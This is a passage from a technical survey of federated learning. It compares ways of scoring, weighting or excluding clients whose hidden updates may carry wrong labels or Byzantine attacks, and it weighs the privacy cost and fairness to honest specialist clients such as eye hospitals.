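- **The Ugly.** If a round makes the model worse, each of its clients gets −1.

If the example's rounds run in the order AB, AC, BC, then A scores 0 and B and C score −1 each. Suppose A and B then train again and add 2 points. The scores are now 1 for A, −1 for B and −2 for C. B and C have equal effects, but C scores lower because it missed the fourth round. Chance differences like this even out only over many rounds.

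In the 2020 tests, each client had the same mix of classes but a different share of random labels, from none to all. After 100 rounds, the rules ranked the clients better than chance in all 12 settings, though less accurately when there were more clients. The researchers also tested clients that reversed their updates and free-riders that sent only zeros. These are the average scores on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network and one misbehaving client:

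| Clients (per round) | Honest | Reversed updates | Honest | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2) | −4.8 | −27.8 | −4.5 | −25.0 |
| 25 (5) | −7.1 | −26.3 | −7.8 | −14.3 |
| 100 (10) | −10.2 | −14.9 | −10.2 | −9.4 |

With 100 clients, the free-rider scored slightly better than the honest clients did on average.

Noise is one reason. In the three-client example, the difference between A and B equals the result of the AC round minus that of the BC round. If chance moves each result by about 2 points and the true difference is 1 point, the server needs 96 rounds before the difference is twice its standard error. For a difference of half a point, it needs 384 rounds. With 100 clients and ten per round, each client takes part only about ten times in 100 rounds.

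More rounds don't help if the clients' effects on the model don't add. For example, B and C might both be eye hospitals. When either trains with clinic A, the model improves, but when B and C train together, it drifts towards the rare disease and loses 2 points on a test set of mostly common cases. The equations then give both hospitals a negative score, although both are honest and useful. This problem didn't arise in the 2020 tests because the clients differed only in their wrong labels.

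The ranking also reveals something about each client that secure aggregation was supposed to hide. A client could work out the ranking too if it has test data, knows who took part and receives every new model. To prevent this, Pejó and colleagues suggest having every client take part in every round, hiding the participants' identities, or adding noise for differential privacy, but any of these would also stop the operator from getting the scores.

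A server may be able to recover individual updates as well as a ranking of clients. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) describes an attack that combines the sums from many rounds with statistics on how often each user took part. In simulations with up to thousands of participants, the attack recovered both the list of who took part in each round and their individual updates.

### Comparing overlapping groups

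If the server forms several groups in the same round, it doesn't have to compare early rounds with late ones. But it must choose the groups carefully. If $S_{AB}$, $S_{AC}$ and $S_{BC}$ are the sums of the updates from three pairs in one round, then

$$\tfrac12\,(S_{AB}+S_{AC}-S_{BC}) = \Delta_A,$$

which is A's update, exactly what secure aggregation should hide.

In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) choose groups so that no combination of the group sums isolates a single client's update. They put 15 clients into eight overlapping groups of four, which gives each client the privacy of secure aggregation among four clients instead of 15. The server tests each group's model on 100 images and infers which clients, if corrupted, would best explain the groups that fail. A client in a group that passes is probably clean. A test round takes about twice as much communication as an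 ordinary round, and the experiments used only one test round.

In a test on CIFAR-10, all 15 clients had the same mix of classes, and five of them labelled horses as deer. Without a defence, the model classified 38.4 percent of horses as deer. An approximate geometric median, which also works with secure aggregation, reduced this to 25.2 percent, and one version of FedGT reduced it to 5.3 percent.

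The same version did badly on skin images, where honest clients differed from one another. It excluded too many honest clients, which lowered the average accuracy per class from 63.3 to 60.7 percent with no malicious clients and from 60.3 to 54.9 percent with five. A more cautious version, which excludes only the estimated number of malicious clients, reached 62.9 and 61.4 percent in the same two settings. But on CIFAR-10, the model trained with the cautious version still misclassified 18.6 percent of horse images.

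*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) applies the Good, Bad and Ugly rules to overlapping groups and repeats the comparison every round. Five of the 15 clients in the tests below had shifted labels. The figures are F1 scores, which are 1 when a method flags every corrupted client and no honest ones.

| Clients' data | Three rules, repeated | FedGT, repeated | Cosine to the combined update |
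|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, same class mix | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Skin images | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The three rules beat the cosine method in both tests where honest clients differed, even though the cosine method requires each client's own update. On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=0.5$, the rules took 11 rounds to reach a score above 0.7. With only one corrupted client in that setting, their score averaged 0.72 but varied widely between runs.

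Repeating the tests weakens privacy. Late in training, a client's model hardly changes from one round to the next, so a server could combine groups from neighbouring rounds to isolate one client's model. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave the design of groups that prevent this to future work.

### Letting clients score one another

If all the hospitals take part in every round, each can help with the scoring by subtracting its own update from the sum. A hospital could then run a leave-one-out test on itself and report the result, but it would have a reason to exaggerate its contribution.

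Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, propose Everybody-Else, which scores each client using only the other clients' reports. Each client reports how much the other clients' updates add, both on top of its own update and without it. A client's raw score is based on the average of the others' reports, because each of those reports covers a group that includes it. The server then rescales the scores so they add up to the total gain.

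In one of the paper's examples, A contributes nothing, B contributes 1 point and C contributes 2. Their Shapley values are 0, 1 and 2, but their Everybody-Else scores are 0.75, 1 and 1.25. These scores rank the clients correctly, but they give A a quarter of the credit despite its contributing nothing. A could raise its share to half by falsely reporting that B and C add nothing, which would lower their raw scores to 0.25 and 0.5 before rescaling. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that clients can lower one another's scores and suggest using the median of the reports, which would help only if enough of them are honest.

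With honest reports from nine clients on CIFAR-10, the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with approximate Shapley values, compared with 0.68 for leave-one-out. The server has to give every client its test set, which must represent the whole population. Pejo, Biczok and Frank (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, found that changing how the server combines updates could substantially alter contribution scores, even without an attacker.

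### Proving a property of a hidden update

A server can also require each client to give a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update meets some condition. *Modular Federated Learning* (2025) lists the three properties such a proof needs. Completeness means an honest client can prove a true statement, soundness means a dishonest client has almost no chance of proving a false one, and zero-knowledge means the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

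To prove that an update's norm, or length, is within a limit, a client sends a commitment, which is an encoded version of the update that hides its values but prevents the client from changing them later, and then a proof that the committed update is within the limit. The system must also ensure that the same values go into the sum, or the client could prove one update and submit another. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients rescale their updates to a standard length and commit to every parameter and to the original length. Rounding makes the rescaled length slightly inexact, so the proof must allow a small tolerance.

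Some proofs leave a larger gap. *Armadillo* (2025) describes an approximate proof about an update's largest entry. A client passes if that entry is below one bound and fails if it is above a second, higher bound, but a client whose entry is in between may pass. The scheme therefore can't rely on this proof alone.

In the earlier example with ten updates, a norm limit stops a client from sending (−100, 0). But all ten original updates have length 1, including those from the client with reversed labels and the client that harms the rare class, so a limit of 1 lets them all through and the server gets the plain average.

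A client can prove more than the length of its update. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) mentions proofs that a client carried out a training step correctly, but notes that practical systems keep the statements being proved simple to limit clients' computation. Even a proof of correct training doesn't show that the data are right, because a hospital whose clerk mistyped the labels can still prove that it trained on them correctly.

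The same problem affects proofs about test results. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) uses threshold-based proofs when clients evaluate a model, but a client that chooses its own test examples can choose easy ones. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) warns that a valid proof can accompany a loss that overstates the model's quality, or an update that barely affects what the model does. It adds proofs that the update is large enough and changes how the model processes a fixed set of probe inputs. These would catch a free-rider that returns the model unchanged, but training on wrong labels can also produce large changes.

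### Testing updates on other clients' data

Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, test hidden updates on examples from other clients, so the server doesn't need a validation set. They use secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result from data that none of them can read. Each client splits every number into random shares. For example, it could split 5 into 3, 9 and 4, which add up to 16 and leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. One share on its own reveals nothing. In each round:

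1. Each client sends shares of its update and of a few training examples to the computers.
2. For each client, the computers pick a random committee of $2m_c+1$ clients, where $m_c$ is the assumed number of corrupted clients.
3. They measure how much the client's model improves accuracy on each committee member's examples, compared with the previous shared model.
4. They drop the highest and lowest $m_c/2$ results and average the rest.
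5. They keep the clients with the best averages, leaving out $m_c$ of them, and also reject updates whose norm is too large compared with the median.
6. They reveal only the sum of the accepted updates.

With 100 clients and $m_c=10$, each committee has 21 members, and the computers drop the five highest and five lowest results. This limits the influence of dishonest members but can also hurt specialists. If 20 of the 100 clients are eye hospitals, a committee includes about four on average. Another eye hospital's update may help only on those members' data, and the computers then drop their results because they are among the five highest. The method also excludes ten clients in every round, even if all 100 are honest.

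The tests used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, with Dirichlet $\alpha=0.5$. The table shows accuracy after 500 rounds. In the attack columns, the attacker tailored its updates to each defence.

| Method | MNIST, tailored attack | CIFAR-10, tailored attack | CIFAR-10, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm limit based on the median | 88.3% | 21.8% | 79.1% |
| Norm limit based on public data | 45.4% | 12.2% | 78.6% |
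| Cosine similarity | 86.3% | 22.1% | 78.1% |
| SLVR | 97.4% | 73.3% | 78.1% |

On CIFAR-10, SLVR did far better against tailored attacks but had no advantage when clients simply had wrong labels.

Another test is more relevant to honest clients with unusual data. The federation began with MNIST digits, and some clients later switched to photographs of house numbers. Their updates had larger norms, so limits based on public MNIST data rejected all of them. SLVR adapted to the new data because it tested updates on the clients' current examples. Choi and colleagues had switched off SLVR's own norm limit for this test.

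The computation is slow. For a medium-sized image model and 20 clients, the accuracy check took 429 seconds on a simulated local network and 3,471 seconds, almost an hour, on a simulated long-distance one. These times grow in line with the size of one committee, which suggests they cover only one client. If so, checking all 20 in turn over the long-distance network would take about 19 hours per round, although the checks can run in parallel. The norm check exchanged 9.6 gigabytes of data. The timings assume that the computers follow the protocol, and protecting against computers that don't would take longer.

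The operator never learns which clients the method rejected. This protects their privacy, but nobody can then tell a clinic that its scanner is faulty, or notice that the method rejects the same eye hospital every time.

### Running checks inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. It can also prove to outsiders which program it is running. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, proposed using such hardware for private computations on data from phones. Google now trains Gboard models with a system based on this design, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues describe in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026).

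Phones in this system upload encrypted training data instead of updates. Each upload comes with a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which itself runs inside trusted hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. The policies and programs appear in a public log, so outsiders can check what Google may do with the data. Google reports that training is faster, models are more accurate, and privacy guarantees are stronger than under its previous system.

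The programs are written in Python, so an operator could in principle use one to calculate any of the scores in the previous sections, or to look for faults that are hard to see in updates, such as duplicate examples. The design lets the operator keep a processing step secret if that step handles each user's data separately. A score that compares users would have to be in the public program, where an attacker could study it, although the operator could load the thresholds separately.

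The program could exclude suspicious clients without telling the operator who they were, but releasing individual scores would break the promise that all results are anonymous. Even hidden exclusions complicate differential privacy, because one client's data might determine whether the program accepts another client, which gives the first client more influence on the result.

Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limitations. The hardware also cannot verify whether a phone's text is genuine or was typed to manipulate the model. Intel's OpenFL puts trusted hardware at the clients as well, so the server can check which program produced an update, but a correct program can still train on wrong labels.

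### Looking for faults in the population

An operator who wants to fix a software bug may not need to know which clients have it. Suppose each of 1,000 phones checks whether its images are upside down, and the server receives only the total number of faulty phones, with noise added. Differential privacy with $\varepsilon=1$ requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 for this count. If 200 phones have the fault, the noisy total will be close to 200. But if only one of ten hospitals has it, the standard deviation of the noise is larger than the true count of one.

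Engineers can only count what they know to look for. The generative models that Augenstein and colleagues used to find joined-up words in simulated keyboard data can reveal unexpected faults. In another of their 2019 experiments, a simulated bug inverted the colours of handwritten characters on some phones. They trained one image generator on phones where a classifier did well and another on phones where it did badly. The second generator produced characters with inverted colours, so an engineer could recognise the bug without seeing any user's handwriting.

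This approach could also help distinguish unusual data from bad data. If a generator trained on clients with low accuracy produced clear scans of a rare disease, an eye specialist could recognise them as genuine. But differential privacy hides what only one or two clients have, so the method would need many eye hospitals. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest that clients could also generate artificial examples for a shared test set, but any client with wrong labels would add its errors to that set.

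| Option | What the server learns | Main cost | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round results and participation lists | A rough ranking of clients | Many rounds and a test set | Clients whose effects depend on who else takes part |
| Overlapping groups | Sums for small groups and a list of suspects | Extra communication and weaker privacy | Honest clients with unusual data |
| Clients scoring one another | Each client's report on the rest | A test set shared with every client | False reports and credit for free-riders |
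| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether each update meets a stated condition | Computing by clients | Bad data that produce a valid update |
| Tests on other clients' data (SLVR) | The sum of the accepted updates | Heavy computing and communication | Who was rejected, and data that few others share |
| Trusted hardware | Anonymous results from published programs | Special hardware and uploads of encrypted data | False data and flaws in the hardware |
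| Private statistics and generative models | Patterns shared by many clients | Added noise, and experts to inspect the output | Faults at only one or two clients |

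## Turning scores into weights and exclusions

Before the server can act on scores, the operator has to decide how to combine them, whether a bad score should reduce a client's weight or exclude the client entirely, how many rounds of evidence to collect, and how a client can recover. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, made all these choices in one system and counted how many honest updates it rejected.

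### Combining two scores

Their server holds 1,000 labelled images. In each round it applies each client's update to the shared model on its own and measures the change in accuracy, $g_k$. An honest client with unusual data may well lower the accuracy, so the server doesn't require an improvement. It compares the change with those of the other clients in the round:

$$z_k = \frac{g_k - m}{1.4826\;\mathrm{MAD}}.$$

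Here $m$ is the median change and MAD is the median distance from $m$. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the changes follow a bell curve.

The same update can therefore pass in one round and fail in another. Suppose the eye hospital's update lowers accuracy by 1 point, as in the earlier example, and the median client's update raises it by 1 point. If the MAD is 0.2 points, the hospital's $z$ is −6.7, but if the clients differ more and the MAD is 0.5 points, $z$ is −2.7.

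The other score measures direction and length:

$$D_k = \frac{1+c_k}{2}\; e^{-\max(0,\; r_k-1.5)},$$

where $c_k$ is the cosine similarity between the client's update and the coordinate-wise median of all the updates, and $r_k$ is the update's norm divided by the median norm. The server accepts an update only if

$$z_k \ge -3.5 \quad\text{and}\quad D_k \ge 0.55.$$

For an update of ordinary length, the second condition means a cosine of at least 0.1. An update that points in exactly the same direction as the median fails if it is more than 2.1 times as long. In the earlier example with ten updates, the clinics get a $D$ of 1 and the client that harms the rare class gets 0.9. The eye hospitals' updates are at right angles to the median, so they get 0.5 and the server rejects them.

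If clients must pass both scores, an honest client fails when either score is wrong about it. Combining scores protects honest clients only if the scores are wrong about different clients. Here both scores compare a client with the others in its round, so an honest client with unusual data, such as an eye hospital, can easily fail both.

The server also computes a trust score, which sets the weight of each accepted update. It starts from

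$$B_k = 0.4\,A_k + 0.2\,C_k + 0.3\,D_k + 0.1\,U_k.$$

$A_k = 1/(1+e^{-z_k})$ turns the validation score into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for the median client. $C_k$ is a running average of the client's past $A$ values, and it loses a fifth of its value after each rejection. $U_k$ is the share of the last ten rounds in which the client took part. The trust score $T_k$ adds a small bonus if the client has improved:

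$$T_k = B_k + 0.1\,(1-B_k)\,\max(0,\; A_k - \bar A_k),$$

where $\bar A_k$ is its recent average.

Shrestha and Joshi chose the thresholds and weights in advance and did not test other values. The term $U_k$ is hard to justify in their test because the server picked participants at random, so the term raised or lowered a client's trust by luck.

### Weighting compared with exclusion

The test used MNIST with 50 clients, ten of which trained in each of 100 rounds. Ten of the 50 clients labelled every digit as the next one up. Shrestha and Joshi ran each setting five times with different random seeds, using the same clients and the same data for every method. The table shows average final accuracy.

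| Method | No attack, $\alpha=0.5$ | Flipped labels, $\alpha=0.5$ | Flipped labels, $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.58% | 72.82% | 79.63% |
| Trimmed mean | 98.5% | 77.47% | 89.40% |
| Weighting by $A$ only | – | 98.39% | 96.54% |
| Weighting by trust | 98.54% | 98.41% | 96.43% |
| Trust and screening | 98.45% | 98.37% | 95.25% |

At $\alpha=0.5$, screening rejected 95.82 percent of malicious updates and kept 90.30 percent of honest ones. At $\alpha=0.1$, it rejected 88.55 percent of malicious updates and kept 76.90 percent of honest ones. The methods that only changed the weights accepted every malicious update, yet they matched screening's accuracy at $\alpha=0.5$ and exceeded it by about 1.2 points at $\alpha=0.1$, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

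Weighting by the current round's $A$ also did as well as the full trust score, so the client's history and the direction score added nothing to accuracy in this test.

The trimmed mean did badly partly because it dropped only one value at each end. Ten of the 50 clients were corrupted and each round used ten clients, so about 65 percent of rounds included at least two corrupted ones. The full system also trims 10 percent at each end, rounded down, which removes nothing unless all ten clients pass the screening. Its results therefore come almost entirely from the weights and exclusions.

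In the ten-update example, if the server uses $D$ alone as the weight and excludes nobody, the combined update is (0.85, 0.06), which slightly improves the model on the rare disease. If the server also excludes every client with a $D$ below 0.55, the combined update is (0.97, −0.08), which makes the model worse at recognising the disease. The average of the honest updates is (0.75, 0.25).

There are still reasons to exclude. Shrestha and Joshi point out that an accepted update may earn its sender credit, payment or the right to take part again. A low weight also gives little protection against a very long update. A client with $A$, $C$ and $D$ all near zero still gets a trust score of about 0.02 for having taken part in two of the last ten rounds. If its update is 1,000 times as long as normal, it counts as much as 33 honest updates with a trust score of 0.6. The test couldn't reveal this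 problem because clients with flipped labels don't send such long updates. An operator who relies on weights alone should also limit the length of updates.

### What a rejection means

The rejection rates don't give the chance that a rejected update was honest, which also depends on how common malicious updates are. If a share $\pi$ of updates is malicious, and the server rejects a share $r_m$ of the malicious ones and $r_h$ of the honest ones, then

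$$\Pr(\text{honest} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,r_h}{(1-\pi)\,r_h + \pi\, r_m}.$$

With the rates from the test, 1,000 updates give these results:

| Malicious share | Rates from | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Honest share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $\alpha=0.5$ | 192 | 78 | 29% |
| 20% | $\alpha=0.1$ | 177 | 185 | 51% |
| 2% | $\alpha=0.5$ | 19 | 95 | 83% |
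| 0.1% | $\alpha=0.5$ | 1 | 97 | 99% |

The last two rows assume that the rates stay the same when there are fewer malicious clients. This is plausible for honest updates, since the server also rejected 10.1 percent of them when no client was malicious.

If 2 percent of updates are malicious, the server rejects five honest updates for every malicious one. Screening is then worthwhile only if accepting a malicious update does at least five times as much harm as losing an honest one. If 0.1 percent are malicious, both ratios rise to about 100.

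Requiring a more extreme score before rejecting a client might not have prevented these errors. If honest clients' scores followed a bell curve, only about one in 4,300 would fall below −3.5, so the validation test would almost never reject an honest client. The actual rate was 10 percent, so either honest changes in accuracy don't follow a bell curve, ten clients are too few to estimate the spread of those changes, or the direction test did most of the rejecting. Shrestha and Joshi don't give separate figures for the two tests. An operator would do better to set each threshold from the share of honest updates it rejects in rounds believed to be clean. That share also changes during training. According to *FLARE* (2025), honest updates varied 2.3 times as much in early rounds as after the model had settled, so its thresholds change with the stage of training.

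### Building a reputation over several rounds

A server can exclude far fewer honest clients by waiting for repeated rejections, provided that its errors are independent from round to round. With the $\alpha=0.5$ rates, a server that excludes a client only after rejecting at least four of its last five updates would exclude 98 percent of malicious clients and 0.04 percent of honest ones. If 2 percent of clients are malicious, only 2 percent of the excluded clients would be honest, whereas 83 percent of the updates rejected in single rounds would come from honest clients.

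The trust scores in the test support waiting before excluding a client. By round 100 they separated honest from malicious clients completely at $\alpha=0.5$ and almost completely at $\alpha=0.1$, although single-round screening at $\alpha=0.1$ was still rejecting nearly a quarter of honest updates. But the malicious clients behaved the same way in every round, which made them easier to identify. Waiting is also slow, because a client that trains in a fifth of the rounds needs about 25 rounds to send five updates, and a phone may never send a second one.

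Waiting does not help an honest client that fails for the same reason every time. At $\alpha=0.1$, the server may have rejected about a quarter of the updates from each of the 40 honest clients, or every update from nine of them, since both give the same overall rate. Shrestha and Joshi acknowledge that their figures don't show which honest clients the server rejected.

Systems differ in how quickly a client can regain trust. Shrestha and Joshi's formula recalculates trust whenever a client takes part, so past behaviour counts mainly through $C$, which has a weight of 0.2. A client with a steady record and a $D$ of 0.9 has a trust score of about 0.59, while a client whose last several updates were all bad gets about 0.53 as soon as it sends one ordinary update. This quick recovery helps a hospital that has just repaired its scanner, but it would also help an attacker that alternates between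 good and bad updates. *FLARE* makes reputation slower to gain than to lose, which discourages alternation but also delays the hospital's recovery.

Reputation can also work when the server sees only the combined model. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), every client starts with a reputation of 1. After a round that harms the model, the server multiplies the reputation of everyone who took part by a number below 1. After a good round, it multiplies their reputations by a number slightly above 1, but no reputation can exceed 1. The server chooses clients with low reputations less often.

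Honest clients lose reputation whenever they share a round with an attacker. If a bad round halves a client's reputation and a good one raises it by 10 percent, the client needs eight good rounds to make up for one bad one. If 2 percent of clients are malicious and each round includes ten clients, an honest client shares about one round in six with an attacker. It gets only five good rounds for each bad one, so its reputation falls too, until the server has made attackers rare enough for it to recover.

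A longer record also protects against rounds in which malicious clients happen to be the majority, which can occur even when they are a minority overall. *DROP* (2025), which groups similar updates and penalises the suspicious group, keeps penalties and rewards across rounds for this reason. In Shrestha and Joshi's setting, malicious clients make up at least half of the ten participants in about 2 percent of rounds, and the median that both scores depend on is unreliable in those rounds.

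Badidi and Elharrouss (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Federated Aggregation for Privacy-Aware Multicentric Healthcare AI*, designed a system for hospitals that never excludes anyone permanently. Each trust score combines three things: the update's direction relative to the median, the steadiness of its length over time, and how closely the hospital's reported label mix matches the overall mix. The server averages this equally with the previous trust score. A hospital's weight is proportional to

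$$(0.1 + 0.9\,q_k)\; T_k\; n_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the direction score for the current round and $n_k$ is the number of examples. The 0.1 keeps one bad round from silencing a hospital. The server also chooses hospitals partly by computing capacity and partly by how rarely they have taken part, so one with low trust still gets chances to prove itself.

In simulations with a small CIFAR-10 model, 30 percent of clients were Byzantine, reversing their updates and making them five times as long. The method reached 33.4 percent accuracy, compared with 5.4 percent for FedAvg and 30.0 percent for the coordinate-wise median. Yet the final trust scores averaged 0.64 for honest clients and 0.54 for Byzantine ones, so trust alone would have given a Byzantine client 84 percent of an honest client's weight. In a test with 20 percent of clients Byzantine, removing only the limit on update length lowered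 accuracy from 36.0 to 29.9 percent, while removing only the smoothing over rounds lowered it to 35.6 percent.

The label-mix term lowers the scores of specialist clients. If 5 percent of all scans show disease but 40 percent of a hospital's do, the hospital's score on this term falls from 1 to about 0.6.

### Who bears the errors

A filter may wrongly reject some honest clients more often than others. Under q-FFL, honest clients with high losses send longer updates, so a filter that removes the longest updates is more likely to reject them than other honest clients. *FUSE* proposes a filter meant to spare them. In its tests, each round had ten honest clients and four Byzantine ones, and the server could reject up to four updates. The filter rejected at most 9.7 percent of the honest updates with the highest losses, while rejecting four of the 14 updates at random would have removed 29 percent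 of them.

The server uses 20 trusted examples per class to work out the direction in which each class moves the model, then checks whether a client's update could be a mixture of those directions. An eye hospital with data on a rare disease passes if the disease is one of the classes. If the server has no examples of the disease, much of the hospital's update may not match any mixture, which counts against the hospital.

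A rejected hospital loses influence and perhaps payment. Its patients, and patients elsewhere with the same disease, get a model that is worse at recognising that disease. The operator may not notice, because overall accuracy hardly changes.

An appeal needs evidence that the original score didn't use, because rerunning the same test on the same validation set would give the same answer. A hospital could have an outside specialist confirm the labels on a random sample of its scans, or supply ten confirmed scans of the disease for the server to test on. It could also show that its scanner or software was faulty and has been fixed.

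Shrestha and Joshi suggest probation instead of a single permanent threshold, but they didn't test it. If probation means that the server keeps scoring the hospital's updates but gives them zero weight, it may never end, because the shared model never learns the disease. The server could instead train a second copy of the model with the hospital's updates, and after some rounds compare the two copies on common cases and on the confirmed scans. Passing would show that the hospital's data help with the disease, though it wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

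None of this is practical for anonymous phones. If the operator knows the phones' language, region or model, it can at most check whether rejections are concentrated in one of these groups and loosen the threshold if they are.

### When plain averaging beats filtering

Robust rules guard against clients that can send anything. Wrong labels are a more limited threat, and *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that plain averaging can have a better guarantee than robust rules in this case. The proof assumes that no corrupted client's gradient is further than some distance $A$ from the average of the honest clients' gradients.

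In a simple classifier, wrong labels can't produce an arbitrarily long gradient. The gradient for each class is the input multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others). If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the difference is −0.1 when the label is "cat" and 0.9 when it isn't. The difference stays between −1 and 1 whatever the label.

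Let $\delta$ be the share of corrupted clients and $\xi$ the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. Ignoring constant factors, the squared gradient that remains after long training is at most

$$\delta^2 A^2 \;\text{ for plain averaging}, \qquad \rho^2 \xi^2 \;\text{ for a robust rule},$$

where $\rho$ measures how far the rule can stray from the honest average and is at least $\delta/(1-2\delta)$, or 1 if that is smaller. No method can guarantee less than the order of $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$.

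When honest clients are alike, $\xi$ is small and robust rules have the better guarantee. When each client holds a different class, $A$ and $\xi$ are about the same size, and averaging has an error bound of the lowest possible order. If both are 1 and 30 percent of clients are corrupted, the expressions give 0.09 for averaging, 0.30 for centred clipping and 0.56 for the trimmed mean. These are upper bounds on the error, so a robust rule may still do better in practice.

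The experiments measured accuracy on MNIST using a small neural network and ten clients, one of which had flipped labels. FABA repeatedly drops the update farthest from the average, and LFighter sorts the updates into clusters and discards the cluster that looks poisoned.

| Clients' data | Labels flipped at one client | Plain average | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
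| $\alpha=5$ | All | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| $\alpha=0.1$ | 40% | 94.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 89.4% |
| $\alpha=0.1$ | All | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| $\alpha=0.03$ | All | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 75.1% |
| $\alpha=0.01$ | None | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
| $\alpha=0.01$ | All | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

Averaging was best when clients differed extremely, or when they differed strongly and only some labels were wrong. At $\alpha=0.1$ with every label flipped, two of the robust rules beat averaging by 11 points. Shrestha and Joshi also found that plain averaging did badly at $\alpha=0.1$ against clients that mislabelled everything.

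Averaging probably came out ahead because the trimmed mean discarded so much of what honest clients had learned. In the two rows for $\alpha=0.01$, the trimmed mean was already 14.5 points behind when every label was correct. When the labels were flipped, averaging lost 9.5 points and the trimmed mean lost 7.5, which left the trimmed mean still well behind.

In a separate test, each client held images of a single digit. The corrupted client had the only images of its digit, so the model could not have learned to recognise that digit under any rule. Averaging was still the best method, and generally remained so with two or three corrupted clients.

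*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to networks in which clients exchange models with their neighbours, without a server. Even if only one client in ten is corrupted, a client that combines its own model with those of two neighbours may find that one of the three is corrupted. A robust rule has to cope with this larger local share, while the error of a suitably weighted average depends on the share of corrupted clients in the whole network.

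Wrong labels can do serious harm even when that harm is bounded. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) found that carefully chosen wrong labels could do nearly as much damage as manipulating the gradients directly, in tests with small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The damage persisted when the server used the median or the trimmed mean. The case for averaging is therefore stronger when mislabelling is careless or consistent than when an attacker chooses which labels to change.

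### How many clients are compromised in practice

Many tests assume that 20 to 50 percent of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that this is unrealistic for phones. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25 percent would mean 250 million phones. They considered at most 0.1 percent realistic for attackers who alter a phone's data, and 0.01 percent for attackers who break into the phone and alter its updates. At the price they used, about $25 per phone, buying 0.01 percent of a billion phones, or 100,000, would cost about $2.5 million, not including pay for anyone hired to run them.

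They then tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, with the share of malicious clients in this range. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 85.1 percent when 0.1 percent of clients poisoned their data, and to 82.9 percent when 0.01 percent altered their updates. On a dataset of shopping records, altered updates cut accuracy from 85.4 to 76.4 percent. Limiting the length of updates reduced the accuracy loss to 1 point or less on all three datasets tested. This worked about as well as Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean and took far less computation. Capping the amount of data each client could use was also enough to stop most data poisoning.

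Such small shares do little harm because attackers rarely take part. With 0.01 percent of phones compromised and 50 phones per round, one round in 200 includes an attacker. With 5,000 phones per round, about 39 percent of rounds do, so plain averaging without a length limit is riskier in large rounds.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take 1 to 10 percent as the practical range for the share of clients an attacker controls, at least ten times the 2021 figures. They also object to tests that put a fixed number of attackers in every round. If a server picks ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control 71 to be 99 percent sure of having at least four in a round. They also tested backdoors, which the 2021 study left out. With random participation and differing clients, backdoors became less reliable and sometimes visibly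 harmed the model's ordinary accuracy, but several still worked well on images and text. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they list, only three offer a robust rule such as Krum.

Both ranges are based on what attacks would cost, not on counts of attackers in real systems, so they don't cover honest mistakes. A software bug can affect far more than 0.1 percent of phones, and one hospital with a faulty scanner is already 10 percent of a group of ten. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that hospitals and banks are unlikely to alter their updates, since they have contracts and professionally maintained software, but they can still label data incorrectly by mistake.

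### Choosing a response

The evidence suggests these starting points. An operator should still try the chosen method on honest clients alone and count how many it rejects.

| Threat | Honest differences | Trusted data | Starting point | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few compromised phones, well under 1% | Any | None | Plain averaging with limits on update length and example counts | Backdoors |
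| Wrong labels at a minority of clients | Small | None | A robust rule, such as the trimmed mean | Guessing the number of corrupted clients too low |
| Wrong labels at a minority of clients | Extreme, with one or two classes per client | None | Plain averaging with a length limit | Labels chosen to do the most damage |
| Wrong labels at a minority of clients | Moderate to large | Representative, including rare classes | Weighting by validation score, with exclusion only after repeated failures | Rare cases missing from the trusted data |
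| Byzantine clients | Small | None | Centred clipping, or mixing followed by a robust rule | Too many Byzantine clients in one round |
| Byzantine clients | Large | Representative, including rare classes | Weighting by agreement with the root update, with all updates rescaled | Updates tailored to the root data |
| Byzantine clients | Large | None | Checks on who may join, a length limit and, for hospitals, inspections | No useful guarantee from any aggregation rule |
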